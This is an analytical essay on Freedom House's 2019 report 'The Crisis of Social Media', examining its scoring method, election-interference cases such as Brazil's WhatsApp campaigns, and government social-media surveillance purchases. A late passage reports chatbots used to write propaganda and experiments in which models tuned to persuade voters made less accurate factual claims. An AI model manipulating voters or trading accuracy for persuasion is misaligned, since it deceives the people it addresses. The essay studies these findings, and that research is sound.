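# Adrian Shahbaz and Allie Funk's "The Crisis of Social Media" (Freedom on the Net 2019)

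## What the report is and how its figures were made

"The Crisis of Social Media" is the main essay of Freedom on the Net 2019, a survey that rates internet freedom in 65 countries. The American nonprofit Freedom House published it on November 5, 2019. Freedom House, founded in 1941, does research and advocacy on democracy and human rights. It also produces Freedom in the World, a separate annual rating of political rights and civil liberties. Yearly editions of Freedom on the Net began in 2011, after a 2009 pilot covering 15 countries, and the 2019 edition was the ninth.

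Adrian Shahbaz and Allie Funk wrote the essay as Freedom House staff. Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2019) lists Shahbaz as research director for technology and democracy and Funk as a research analyst. They also wrote the two accompanying chapters, on election interference and on government surveillance of social media.

When the series began, many observers expected online platforms to help protesters more than their governments. Protesters organized partly on these platforms in Iran's Green Movement of 2009 and then in the Arab Spring. The expectation had older roots in ideas of internet freedom, which Lokot and Wijermars (2023), in *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, trace to libertarian writing such as John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration of independence for cyberspace. Freedom House writes in *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) that governments could use the same tools from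 the outset to smother dissent and shape opinion. The optimism had faded by 2018, when the edition was titled *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*. Digital authoritarianism means governments' use of digital technology to control their populations.

### The argument

Shahbaz and Funk (2019) argue in *The Crisis of Social Media* that social media once gave ordinary people a cheap way to reach a large audience but has become "a conduit for surveillance and electoral manipulation." Politicians and their supporters use it to distort elections, and governments, including democratic ones, buy software that sifts through citizens' posts. They write that many more states can now afford surveillance on a scale once possible only for the leading intelligence agencies.

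Shahbaz and Funk rank China last for internet freedom and say that China and Russia have done great damage, but they note that the leading platforms are American and call the abuse of those platforms "in large part a product of American neglect." They offer two possible causes of this neglect, naïveté about the internet's power to spread democracy and policymakers' hands-off attitude toward Silicon Valley. They conclude that the future of internet freedom depends on fixing social media and that the United States must lead the effort.

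Shahbaz and Funk argue for the charge of neglect but do not test it. The rating does not measure neglect, and they do not compare countries or platforms under stricter and looser rules. The charge also fits some of their evidence much better than the rest. American regulation could plausibly have changed how false stories spread on Facebook or YouTube, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped Sudan's government from blocking social media for two months, or Chinese administrators from closing accounts on WeChat, a Chinese platform.

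### How the scoring works

Freedom House chooses countries based on the size of their online population, their regional or global importance, and the kind of internet policy they have. The 65 countries in the 2019 edition are therefore not a random sample, though 87 percent of the world's internet users lived in them. More than 70 analysts worked on the edition, most of them local journalists, academics, lawyers or people from advocacy groups.

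The analysts answered 21 questions about each country, divided into three groups. Obstacles to access, worth up to 25 points, covers infrastructure, cost, shutdowns and control over internet providers. Limits on content, worth up to 35, covers blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship and manipulation of online discussion. Violations of user rights, worth up to 40, covers laws against speech, arrests, surveillance, violence and hacking. The points add up to a score from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). Freedom on the Net rates a country Free if it scores 70 or more, Partly Free if it scores 40 to 69, and Not Free if it scores 39 or less.

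According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*, each country report's author proposed draft scores, a regional meeting of authors criticized and adjusted them, and staff then reviewed all the scores for consistency across countries. The 2019 edition was the first in which higher scores were better. In the older system, which Freedom House's *Checklist of Questions* (2015) sets out, 0 was the best score and 100 the worst. Subtracting an old score from 100 converts it to the new scale, and the three bands then match exactly.

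In the 2019 results, 33 countries had declined since June 2018, 16 had improved and 16 had no net change. Fifteen countries were rated Free, 29 Partly Free and 21 Not Free. Iceland scored highest, with 95, and China lowest, with 10. The United States declined for the third straight year, to 77, the same score as Australia and the United Kingdom. Sudan fell furthest, by 10 points, followed by Kazakhstan (6) and Brazil (5). Ethiopia gained 11 points under a new prime minister but still scored only 28.

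Shahbaz and Funk report a ninth consecutive year of global decline in internet freedom. Freedom House explains in the press release, *Social media are a growing conduit for electoral manipulation and mass surveillance* (2019), that more countries' scores fell than rose. This is a count of countries rather than a change in the world average, so a one-point drop in a small country counts as much as Ethiopia's 11-point rise.

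### From country counts to billions of people

The report's two main findings come from tallies separate from these scores. For each country, researchers decided whether a practice had occurred at all. They found that domestic actors interfered online in 26 of the 30 countries that held national votes, and that at least 40 of the 65 countries had "advanced" programs for monitoring social media. They used the same yes-or-no approach to count the 47 countries that arrested people for political, social or religious speech and the 17 that suspended telecommunications networks. One occurrence in the coverage period (June 2018 to May 2019) is enough for a country to be counted, so a shutdown that lasted an evening counts the same as one that lasted two months.

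A country can therefore be on the worst list and still score well. The questionnaire for the next edition, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020 Methodology Questions* (2020), also has 21 questions. The question on state surveillance is worth 6 points of 100 and the one on manipulation of online information is worth 4, so a country could lose every point on both and still score 90.

Shahbaz and Funk (2019), in *Social Media Surveillance*, define social media surveillance as the collection and processing of personal data from digital platforms, often by automated means. They do not say what separates an "advanced" program from an ordinary one, or whether a budget line or call for bids is enough to count or the software has to be running. For Asia, they count programs "under development or in use," which suggests a broad standard. The 2020 questionnaire mentions "artificial intelligence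 and other advanced technology" but does not define the phrase. Freedom House released a spreadsheet of surveillance and election data alongside the report.

The missing definition matters because of what happened to the number 40 afterward. In the printed booklet, Freedom House's *The Crisis of Social Media* (2019), a graphic turns it into people: 89 percent of internet users, "or nearly 3 billion people," are "being monitored." The arithmetic is simple. About 3.8 billion people were online, and 87 percent of them, or 3.3 billion, lived in the countries assessed. Take 89 percent of 3.3 billion and the result is 2.9 billion. (The booklet's own table of users by country adds up to 3.32 billion, which gives 2.96 billion.)

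The figure is the total number of internet users in the countries that have a monitoring program. It includes people who never post, and people whose government bought software to follow a few thousand accounts. Nobody measured how many users any of these systems watched. The 89 percent is a share of users in the 65 countries assessed, not of users worldwide. The same number of people is about 78 percent of the world's 3.8 billion users, if nobody in the unassessed countries is counted as monitored.

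Large countries dominate the share of users. The countries without an advanced monitoring program had 11 percent of the assessed users, or roughly 365 million people. India alone had 466 million, so it must be among the 40 countries with such a program. If Freedom House had not judged India's monitoring "advanced," the count would have dropped from 40 countries to 39, and the share of users from 89 percent to 75.

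Freedom House worded the claim more carefully elsewhere. In its press release, it wrote that it "found evidence of" programs in at least 40 countries, which is a statement about governments. It also worded other statistics in the booklet correctly. For instance, it wrote that 71 percent of users "live in countries where" the authorities arrested or imprisoned people for what they posted. The surveillance graphic would have been accurate if it had used the same phrase.

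The election figure is calculated the same way. Freedom House states that 93 percent of internet users in the countries that voted were "exposed to" interference by domestic actors. The booklet's user numbers add up to about 1.63 billion people in the 26 affected countries and 133 million in the four without interference, which puts the affected share at 92 or 93 percent. India, the United States and Brazil account for more than half of the 1.63 billion. "Exposed" here means being online in a country where interference took place, whether or not the person saw a false story, lost a connection or changed their vote.

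### Expert judgment and money

The scores rest on judgment. In the methodology for its sister rating, *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016), Freedom House concedes that "an element of subjectivity is unavoidable" and relies on review meetings to keep it in check. Expert coders can record pressure on editors or self-censorship that instruments probing networks from outside would miss, but outsiders have trouble checking the coders' work. In 2019 the analysts for 24 of the 65 countries, including all five with the largest declines, understandably asked to remain anonymous.

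Lokot and Wijermars review earlier academic work that faults ratings such as Freedom House's for their methods, concepts and ideology. A recurring complaint is that Freedom in the World puts civil and political liberty ahead of social and economic rights. Lokot and Wijermars see a similar Western slant in how the field came to define internet freedom. The criticism has some force for Freedom on the Net, whose 2020 questionnaire gives the quality and cost of a connection a combined 9 points out of 100. Freedom House says it applies international human rights standards, above all Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects free expression. That seems a fair defense of measuring liberty, as long as readers do not treat the score as a measure of how well connected a country is.

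Lokot and Wijermars also describe the launch of a ranking as a "public performance," with a theme and a story chosen to win attention, and they observe that the story matters more when the rankings have barely changed. The 2019 edition fits this description, since Shahbaz and Funk call most of the gains marginal and the essay's two main findings come from outside the index.

The 2019 edition received funding from the US State Department's human rights bureau, Google, Verizon Media, the Internet Society and the New York Community Trust. Past funders included Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo, the US Agency for International Development, and the Dutch and German foreign ministries. An encyclopedia entry, *Freedom House*, records the standing complaint that an organization with US funding will favor US interests. In the report, Freedom House responds to this complaint only by naming its donors on the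 contents page.

The text does not seem to favor them. Shahbaz and Funk lower the United States' score, blame American policy for the crisis and criticize Google's YouTube for steering viewers toward more and more radical videos. But they also recommend keeping platforms' broad legal protection from liability for what users post, which suits Google, although many civil liberties groups want the same thing. None of this rules out subtler bias, which would show up in the scores as a gap between Freedom House's ratings of American allies and other people's ratings of the same countries. Lokot and Wijermars do not look for such a gap, since they study how rankings gain authority, not whether the numbers are right.

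### What became of the series

Freedom House's dependence on US funding also proved a practical weakness in 2025, when the government froze foreign aid and the organization lost that funding. Citing "budget constraints," it stopped commissioning a full report from an author in each country for that year's edition. Staff did the research and reviewed the scores, and consulted independent experts on the scores of most countries. That edition still covered 72 countries. In the next, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Vesteinsson (2026) reports on 38, with coverage of the other 34 paused, and finds a 16th consecutive year of decline.

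| Edition | Countries assessed | Declined | Improved | US score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 65 | 33 | 16 | 77 |
| 2025 | 72 | 27 | 17 | 73 |
| 2026 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 73 |

The columns of country counts do not form a trend, because the set of countries changed each time and Freedom House chose the 38 countries to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of control. The counts suggest that the number of declining countries has halved since 2019, while the shares, which fall from 51 percent to 38 percent and then rise to 42 percent, suggest a recovery followed by a relapse. Neither conclusion is safe. The same caution applies to any tally such as "40 of 65."

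A single country's scores are easier to compare across editions, though not perfectly comparable. Freedom House has reworded some questions since 2020. One that covered whether companies must help the government monitor users now covers, more broadly, whether companies' own collection of data infringes on privacy. The United States has lost four points since 2019, three of them in the 2025 edition. Vesteinsson attributes the 2025 drop to new restrictions on civic space, but Freedom House also changed how it produced the scores that year.

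## Interference in the elections of 2018 and 2019

In *Digital Election Interference*, Shahbaz and Funk (2019) report domestic interference in 26 of the 30 countries that voted and divide it into three kinds. Informational measures covertly manipulate online discussion in favor of a government or party, for instance through paid commentators, invented news stories or bots (automated accounts). Technical measures are blocked websites or apps, cut connections and cyberattacks. Legal measures are arrests, criminal charges and new laws that control what people say online around a vote.

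Informational measures appeared in 24 countries, technical measures in at least 14 and legal measures in 12. The average affected country experienced about two of the three. Shahbaz and Funk suggest that informational measures were the most common because they may carry less stigma than arresting an opponent and leaders can deny involvement. Most electoral authorities also had no good way to detect them, and the penalties were small compared with the benefits of winning.

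The informational category is also the loosest, since it covers partisans acting on their own as well as people paid by a party. For the United States, Freedom House wrote on its map of election interference only that "false, misleading, and hyperpartisan content proliferated online," which is probably true of any contested election in a country with social media. Freedom House also made a stricter count of countries where political leaders employed people to covertly shape online opinion. This count covered all 65 countries, whether or not they held a vote, and reached 38, the highest number the survey had recorded.

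### Why domestic actors, and why Partly Free countries

Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election had drawn wide attention to foreign campaigns, and Shahbaz and Funk list newer ones. Before the 2018 US midterms, for example, Microsoft discovered that a unit tied to Russian military intelligence had imitated US Senate and think tank websites to trick visitors into revealing their passwords. Shahbaz and Funk emphasize domestic actors because they found them interfering in most of the countries that held elections. Incumbents can also order an internet provider to block a newspaper or send the police to arrest a blogger, while a foreign agency is limited to tactics such as hacking a party or spreading a rumor. However, Shahbaz and Funk do not count the countries that suffered foreign interference, so it is unclear how much more common domestic interference was.

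Shahbaz and Funk also write that countries rated Partly Free in Freedom in the World were the most likely to lose internet freedom points around elections. They think this may be because elections in these countries are still somewhat competitive, so an incumbent with authoritarian ambitions has a real chance of losing and a reason to cheat. This explanation seems plausible to me for Bangladesh or Zimbabwe, but they don't break down score changes by status.

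A graphic in the booklet places 64 percent of the affected users, about 1 billion people, in Partly Free countries. Freedom House sorted these countries by their Freedom on the Net status, so the graphic cannot support a claim about Freedom in the World ratings, although it seems to. India and Brazil account for 607 million of the 1 billion, and Freedom in the World rated both Free that year.

### Brazil, 2018

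Jair Bolsonaro, a far-right congressman, defeated Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party to win Brazil's presidency in October 2018. The electoral court had convened an advisory council to prepare for trouble, and candidates and news outlets had signed a pact not to share fake news. False stories still spread widely, many of them on WhatsApp, Facebook's encrypted messaging service. According to Freedom House's *Brazil*, the country report for the 2019 edition, 56 percent of internet users went online only by phone. Many phone plans allowed unlimited use of certain apps but restricted the rest of the internet, and some observers thought this helped rumors spread on WhatsApp.

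According to Shahbaz and Funk, operatives used software to scrape phone numbers from Facebook and sorted them by location, gender or income. The software then automatically added the owners to a network of WhatsApp groups, some of which averaged more than 1,000 posts a day. The groups' administrators sent out misleading memes about Haddad and mobilized members to harass critics.

People other than Bolsonaro's supporters also used these tools. For the BBC's *How WhatsApp is being abused in Brazil's elections*, reporters interviewed companies that sold the software and people linked to different campaigns. Some of the devices could send up to 300,000 messages at a time. In its summary of the investigation, *WhatsApp utilized in mass messaging for political advertising in Brazil*, the privacy association IAPP writes that campaigners used scraping on behalf of various parties and candidates.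 Shahbaz and Funk mention scraping only in connection with Bolsonaro.

On October 18, ten days before Brazil's runoff, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported a separate campaign in which companies were paying marketing firms to send bulk messages against the Workers' Party. Some contracts were worth as much as 12 million reais ($3.2 million), according to BuzzFeed News's *As Facebook Shows Off Its "Election War Room," A Massive WhatsApp Scandal*. Brazilian law forbids companies to donate to campaigns. Bolsonaro denied wrongdoing and called the messages voluntary support.

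Within a day, WhatsApp sent the marketing firms cease-and-desist letters and banned their accounts, according to WTVQ's *WhatsApp tells companies to stop spam amid Brazil elections*. It also said it had banned hundreds of thousands of accounts since August for behaving like spammers. The Rio Times reported that in 2019 Ben Supple, who managed WhatsApp's election policy, publicly acknowledged that companies had violated its terms by sending bulk messages during the election.

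Haddad's coalition filed two suits asking Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) to remove Bolsonaro from office. The judges unanimously dismissed both on October 28, 2021. In the TSE's *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral 0601968-80.2018.6.00.0000* (2021), Luis Felipe Salomão, the judge responsible for the case, found it proven that supporters and people close to Bolsonaro had used WhatsApp for mass messaging that benefited the campaign. WhatsApp had detected signs of bulk sending by two marketing firms in October 2018, and one firm had advertised a capacity of up to 75,000 messages a day.

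Salomão could not establish what the messages said, whether they were false, how many were sent or how voters responded. He also could not establish how far the candidates took part or whether companies paid. Most of the evidence was probably gone by the time WhatsApp answered the court's questions in November 2019, because the company kept limited user records for at most six months. The Brazilian newspaper O Popular reported in *TSE forma maioria contra cassação de Bolsonaro* that two other judges did not think the evidence showed that the scheme had even existed.

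The judges had too little evidence to decide how grave the abuse was, so their ruling does not mean that the messages had no effect. Brazilian law required them to find only that the abuse was grave, not that it could have changed the result. A majority of the TSE also ruled that, in future cases, mass messaging with disinformation can count as an abuse of economic power. The ruling supports Shahbaz and Funk's account only in part. The bulk messaging is well established, but the evidence for the corporate funding, which they say "reportedly" happened, still comes from journalism.

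### India and the Philippines

India's two largest parties used similar methods in the general election of April and May 2019. Shahbaz and Funk write that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) deployed 1.2 million supporters, and the opposition Indian National Congress 800,000, to create and spread disinformation on WhatsApp, Facebook and other platforms. These are the sizes of the parties' volunteer networks, and it is unlikely that all 2 million people knowingly spread falsehoods. Shahbaz and Funk do not estimate how many false messages the volunteers sent or how many people read them.

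Prime Minister Narendra Modi also had an app, NaMo, which he owned privately and the BJP ran. Its promoters presented it as a way to follow official news, but millions of its users received misleading and inflammatory posts. Leaders of the National Cadet Corps, the military's youth wing, encouraged its 1.3 million cadets to download NaMo. A researcher found that the app was secretly sending personal data to an analytics company.

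In the Philippines, candidates in the May 2019 elections paid "micro-influencers," people with small or medium followings, to slip endorsements in among pop-culture news and suggestive photos. These posts cost less than celebrity endorsements and looked more sincere. They also carried no advertising label, so candidates could evade spending limits. Public relations firms charged up to 30 million pesos ($580,000) for a three-month campaign. The posts could deceive readers about money without containing anything false, but Shahbaz and Funk count both paid endorsements of this kind and invented stories about opponents as informational interference.

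### Blocked websites and arrests

Egypt held a referendum in April 2019 on constitutional changes that would let President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi stay in power until 2030. Opponents started an online petition called Batel ("void"), which gathered 60,000 signatures on its first day before the authorities blocked it. The organizers put up copies at other addresses, and the authorities blocked those too. In the process they cut off at least 34,000 websites, nearly all unrelated to the petition. The changes passed with a reported 89 percent of the vote.

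Bangladesh used technical and legal measures around its December 2018 election. Officials first blocked Skype, because exiled opposition leaders were using it to talk to activists at home. When that seemed insufficient, they repeatedly restricted mobile internet service across the country, including on election day. A few months before the vote, the government had passed the Digital Security Act, which set prison terms for certain kinds of online "propaganda." Police used it to arrest the editor of the news site Daily71.com. The governing party and its allies won all but 12 of the 300 seats.

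Some technical measures came from outside government. In Mexico, someone took down the website of the opposition National Action Party by flooding it with traffic on the day it published documents critical of the eventual winner, Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Freedom House counts cyberattacks by *suspected* domestic actors, so some of these attributions are weaker than those for official orders to block websites.

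### Did it change votes?

Bradshaw and Howard (2019) also found organized manipulation of social media in 70 countries, up from 48 in 2018 and 28 in 2017, in *The Global Disinformation Order*, a University of Oxford inventory. They counted a country if at least one political party or government agency had used social media to shape opinion at home. This criterion is broader than the one Freedom House used to count 38 countries with covert commentators, and Freedom House covered only 65 countries. Both projects draw partly on press reports, so they are not fully independent, and some of the rise in the Oxford count since 2017 probably reflects journalists looking harder.

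Shahbaz and Funk show that people tried to manipulate elections, and they often end an example with the incumbent's victory, but they do not measure whether the interference won any votes. In Cambodia, officials blocked more than a dozen news outlets around the July 2018 vote, and the ruling party won every seat in the lower house, but the ban on its main rival the year before seems enough to explain that result. In Thailand, opposition parties together won the most votes despite vague and restrictive rules for online campaigning, but the military-backed constitution allowed the head of the junta to stay on as prime minister.

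In Brazil, Bolsonaro won the runoff by about 10 percentage points. To decide the result, WhatsApp messages would have had to switch roughly one voter in 20 from Haddad to Bolsonaro, or keep about twice as many Haddad voters at home. Evangelista and Bruno (2019), in *WhatsApp and political instability in Brazil*, treat Bolsonaro's strategy of reaching different groups of voters directly online as one possible explanation for his victory.

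The most relevant experiment took place before Brazil's next presidential election, in 2022. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had a group of Brazilians stop opening images, videos and audio on WhatsApp in the weeks before the vote, and compared them with a control group. The first group recalled seeing significantly fewer of the false rumors circulating at the time, but they were no better at telling true claims from false ones, and their political views were no less polarized.

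This is good evidence that a few weeks of WhatsApp rumors had little effect on the average user's beliefs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of several years of exposure, which Brazilians had had by 2022. The participants' friends and relatives also kept using WhatsApp as before, so the experiment could not measure any effect the rumors had on a whole community.

Some other research supports Shahbaz and Funk's claim that YouTube tends to steer viewers "toward ever-more radical videos." In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels and found that many people who commented on milder channels later moved on to more extreme ones. This finding does not show that YouTube's recommendations caused the shift.

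Researchers who tracked what people watched found little sign that YouTube's recommendations were leading them to extremist videos. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) followed the browsing of about 310,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020. They found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race or gender, and who often subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites.

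Both browsing studies are American, and the later one took place after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so the evidence is not conclusive about Brazil. Still, the first study covers the period Shahbaz and Funk were writing about, and their claim is stronger than the evidence supports. YouTube clearly hosted Bolsonaro's conspiracy theories and gave him a large audience, but it is much less clear that it radicalized moderate viewers.

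These findings concern informational measures. Technical and legal measures don't depend on persuasion. When a government cuts off mobile internet on election day, people cannot use it to organize or report fraud, whatever they believe. The shutdown also plainly harms their rights, even if it doesn't change the result. The yes-or-no tally of 26 countries does not distinguish a wave of partisan memes from a national shutdown.

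### The trend to 2026

In December 2020, Freedom House launched Election Watch for the Digital Age, a project that assesses the risk of digital interference before a vote. The press release, Freedom House's *Digital Election Interference Widespread in Countries Across the Democratic Spectrum*, extends the earlier count to 40 elections and referendums held between June 2018 and May 2020. Interference affected 88 percent of them, in 32 countries. The 2019 figure was 26 of 30 countries, or 87 percent. The two figures are similar partly because the periods overlap by a year, and with a rate this high it would be hard to detect whether interference had become more common.

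The long-run scores are more informative. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) reports that scores on the question about manipulation of online information fell more over 15 years than scores on any of the other 20. Paid commentators and automated accounts caused much of the decline, but so did pressure on online news outlets to follow the government's line, which is closer to traditional press control. The share of internet users living in countries with progovernment commentators rose from 59 percent in the 2019 edition to 70 percent in the 2025 edition, though the later edition covers seven more countries.

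Some methods from 2019 were still in use. Political parties in South Africa and the Philippines paid influencers, and Bolsonaro's allies spread their claims through influencers and media outlets on WhatsApp, Telegram and YouTube so that the claims looked like spontaneous support. The main new method was generative AI, which lets one operator produce text and images that once required a staff of commentators. According to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a bot network used the chatbot to write posts supporting Ghana's governing party before the presidential election of December 2024, which the party lost. During the crisis between India and Pakistan in April 2025, government-linked influencers on both sides posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content.

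Cheaper posts do not necessarily persuade more people. Conversation with a chatbot may be more persuasive, because the chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for political video ads. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

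In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues, to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

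These effects are much larger than anything researchers have found for bots or WhatsApp rumors, and I think they are the best reason to think manipulation could matter more in future elections than it did in 2018. But the participants had agreed to a conversation about politics and mostly stayed to the end, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. The researchers also measured opinions and stated voting intentions, not votes. A campaign would still have to get undecided people to talk to its software, and neither experiment tested how many would.

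## Government purchases of AI tools to monitor social media

The second main finding of "The Crisis of Social Media" is that governments are buying software to monitor their citizens on social media. Shahbaz and Funk found advanced monitoring programs in 40 of 65 countries, and 15 of those 40 had started or expanded their programs within the past year. In Asia, 13 of the 15 countries assessed had a program in use or under development.

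In September 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, which found that at least 75 of 176 countries (43 percent) used AI for surveillance. He counted facial recognition, "smart city" systems and data-driven policing, but not social media monitoring, so his figure and Freedom House's 62 percent measure different things. Like Shahbaz and Funk, he found that democracies were buying surveillance technology too, and about half of the advanced democracies used at least one of the types he counted. He cautioned that his index did not separate legitimate uses from abuses, and Freedom House's count of 40 countries does not either.

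### How a monitoring system works

A monitoring system first collects data. Software can scrape public pages or retrieve posts through an API (application programming interface), which a platform provides for outside programs. Agencies also buy data from brokers, copy it from phones at borders, and open fake accounts to befriend people whose posts are not public. In China, regulations give the state access to users' posts and metadata, such as who contacted whom and when.

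The software then tries to work out which accounts belong to the same person and adds other records. Several Chinese provinces were reportedly building a "Police Cloud" that would combine social media accounts with phone records, online purchases, biometric data and video footage.

Link analysis uses contacts, messages and shared activity to map who is connected to whom. It can make someone a suspect because of what another person did. Shahbaz and Funk cite a March 2019 report that authorities in Xinjiang detained a Uighur man and interrogated him for three days because one of his WeChat contacts had "checked in" from Mecca. They do not say whether software or an officer spotted the contact, but link analysis finds such connections automatically.

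Sentiment analysis assigns an attitude to each post, such as hostile or supportive. Other software infers where a person lives, where they are now or where they will go next, using information such as check-ins and the places they mention. The system can then compare these results with a list of names, topics or patterns and flag a person for an officer to examine. Early mistakes carry through to later steps. If the software links a person to the wrong account, it also attributes the wrong friends, opinions and movements to them.

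Spyware infects a chosen person's device and can intercept private communications, while social media surveillance covers many people at once and relies mostly on what they share on platforms. Shahbaz and Funk argue that social media surveillance "cannot be dismissed as less invasive," because people reveal their friendships, politics and faith on these platforms. This argument is fair for someone who posts often, but weaker for someone who mainly reads other people's posts.

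Governments monitored social media long before they had AI tools. Iran boasted of 42,000 volunteers who watched online speech. If each read 500 posts a day, together they would read 21 million, so human monitoring can also reach a large scale. But people cannot easily connect each post to its author's contacts, movements and earlier posts.

### What governments bought

"The Crisis of Social Media" gives a price of $1.5 million to $2.5 million for Semptian, a Chinese company, to monitor the online activity of five million people, or 30 to 50 cents a person. The figure comes from The Intercept (2019), whose reporter posed as a customer and exchanged emails with a Semptian employee, Zhu Wenying. Zhu said that monitoring phone calls, text messages and locations as well would cost another $2 million to $5 million, which would raise the price to between 70 cents and $1.50 a person. These quotes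 do not show what any government paid.

Zhu also claimed that the system, called Aegis, covered more than 200 million people in China. Joss Wright of the Oxford Internet Institute told The Intercept that Semptian might have inflated its figures, but that a system of that size was technically feasible. Two people familiar with the company's work said the equipment filtered passing traffic for particular words, phrases or people rather than storing everyone's data at random.

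Aegis is also broader than social media surveillance as Shahbaz and Funk define it. It operates inside phone and internet networks, where it can collect email records, calls, text messages and browsing histories without taking data from a social media platform. In a follow-up article, The Intercept reported that Semptian had supplied security agencies in the Middle East and North Africa. Two sources and Zhu's emails supported this, but Zhu would not name the countries.

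The evidence for Kazakhstan's purchase is weaker still. Shahbaz and Funk cite reports that a firm linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) sold the country a $4.3 million tool for detecting political discontent. Kumenov (2018), in *Report says hackers detected online protest-sniffing software in Kazakhstan*, traces the story to documents that a hacking collective said it had stolen from Kvant, an FSB research institute in Moscow. According to one document, the institute was a subcontractor to a Kazakh company also called Kvant. The Kazakh company's owner confirmed that it was working on a monitoring system but denied any contact with the Russian institute, and BBC Russian found no government procurement records.

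Kazakhstan's information ministry announced in January 2018 that it was setting aside about $5 million for such a system. But Freedom House's own findings on Kazakhstan, summarized in bne IntelliNews' *Growth of popular unrest in Kazakhstan 'met by throttling of internet freedom'* (2019), describe a system in development since 2017 and not yet in use during the coverage period. The essay therefore presents the system as a completed purchase, although Freedom House's country researchers treated it as unfinished.

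According to Shahbaz and Funk, Nigeria's 2018 budget set aside 2.2 billion naira, or about $6.6 million, for a "Social Media Mining Suite," but this figure comes from the proposed budget. The State Security Service had requested that amount, and James (2018), in *No Suspicious Items in 2018 Budget*, reported that the budget ministry defended the item as well conceived. CWP (2022), a Nigerian group that scrutinizes government budgets, found that the final budget act approved only 1.01 billion naira, or about $3 million at the same exchange rate. The act authorized the spending but does not show that a system was ever in operation. Later research from the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network does support the broader point about government purchases, identifying Nigeria as a leading customer for every major surveillance technology studied, including social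 media monitoring.

The American contract is better documented but less clearly about social media. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid the data analytics company Palantir $42.3 million for one year of work related to FALCON, a database tool. Agents use it to find links between people in data from border searches, brokers and other intelligence collection. Social media posts can be part of that data, but the price covers much more than monitoring them, so it isn't directly comparable to Semptian's quote.

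Several other cases are announcements. Vietnam said in October 2018 that it had a new unit that could categorize millions of posts, and Pakistan announced a monitoring program in February 2019. Bangladesh gave its Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit infamous for extrajudicial killings, 1.2 billion taka ($14 million) for equipment to monitor "rumors" in real time. These announcements are good evidence of what governments want, but a government that hopes to frighten critics has reason to exaggerate what its software can do.

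### Documented monitoring

The evidence of actual use is stronger for China because it does not depend on a vendor's claims. A security researcher found an unsecured database with the profiles, messages and shared files of some 364 million Chinese users, updated daily so that police could track them manually. The manual tracking suggests that officers still did much of the work that salespeople attributed to AI.

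Police in London reportedly tracked almost 9,000 activists on both the left and the right, including many who had never been convicted of a crime. They scraped posts from Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, applied sentiment analysis and location tracking, and compiled secret files on each person. In June 2013, the Guardian reported on a police database of almost exactly this size, so at least part of the case probably predates the market boom that Shahbaz and Funk describe.

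Documents leaked in March 2019 showed that US Customs and Border Protection had drawn up a list of 59 activists, journalists, lawyers and Facebook group administrators for closer scrutiny at the Mexican border. Authorities arrested nine of them. The list is clear evidence that officials singled people out for activism and reporting, but Shahbaz and Funk do not show that an automated tool chose the names, and officials could have compiled a list that short by hand.

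### Errors

Shahbaz and Funk argue that there is little if any public evidence that these tools protect security better than less invasive methods. They cite research that puts the accuracy of language-processing tools at 70 to 80 percent, and warn that the tools can easily misread slang and languages other than English. The resulting false positives can put innocent people on watch lists without their knowledge.

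An accuracy of 80 percent is worse than it sounds, because real threats are rare. Suppose an agency searches a million posts, 100 of which are real threats, with a tool that is right 80 percent of the time on both threats and harmless posts. The tool flags 80 of the threats, but it also flags 20 percent of the 999,900 harmless posts, or 199,980, so only about one flagged post in 2,500 is a threat. A tool that is right 99 percent of the time flags 99 threats and 9,999 harmless posts, so about one flagged post in 100 is a threat.

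Agencies can reduce the number of wrong flags by searching fewer posts. If investigators have good reason to look at 10,000 posts that include the same 100 threats, the tool that is 99 percent accurate produces 99 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. This is a strong argument for targeted searches over monitoring the whole population.

The arithmetic also changes when a government is looking for critics, who are much more common than terrorists. The table adds a case in which one post in ten criticizes the government.

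| What the agency searches | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 posts with 100 threats | 80 found, 199,980 wrongly flagged | 99 found, 9,999 wrongly flagged |
| 10,000 selected posts with 100 threats | 80 found, 1,980 wrongly flagged | 99 found, 99 wrongly flagged |
| 1,000,000 posts with 100,000 criticisms | 80,000 found, 180,000 wrongly flagged | 99,000 found, 9,000 wrongly flagged |

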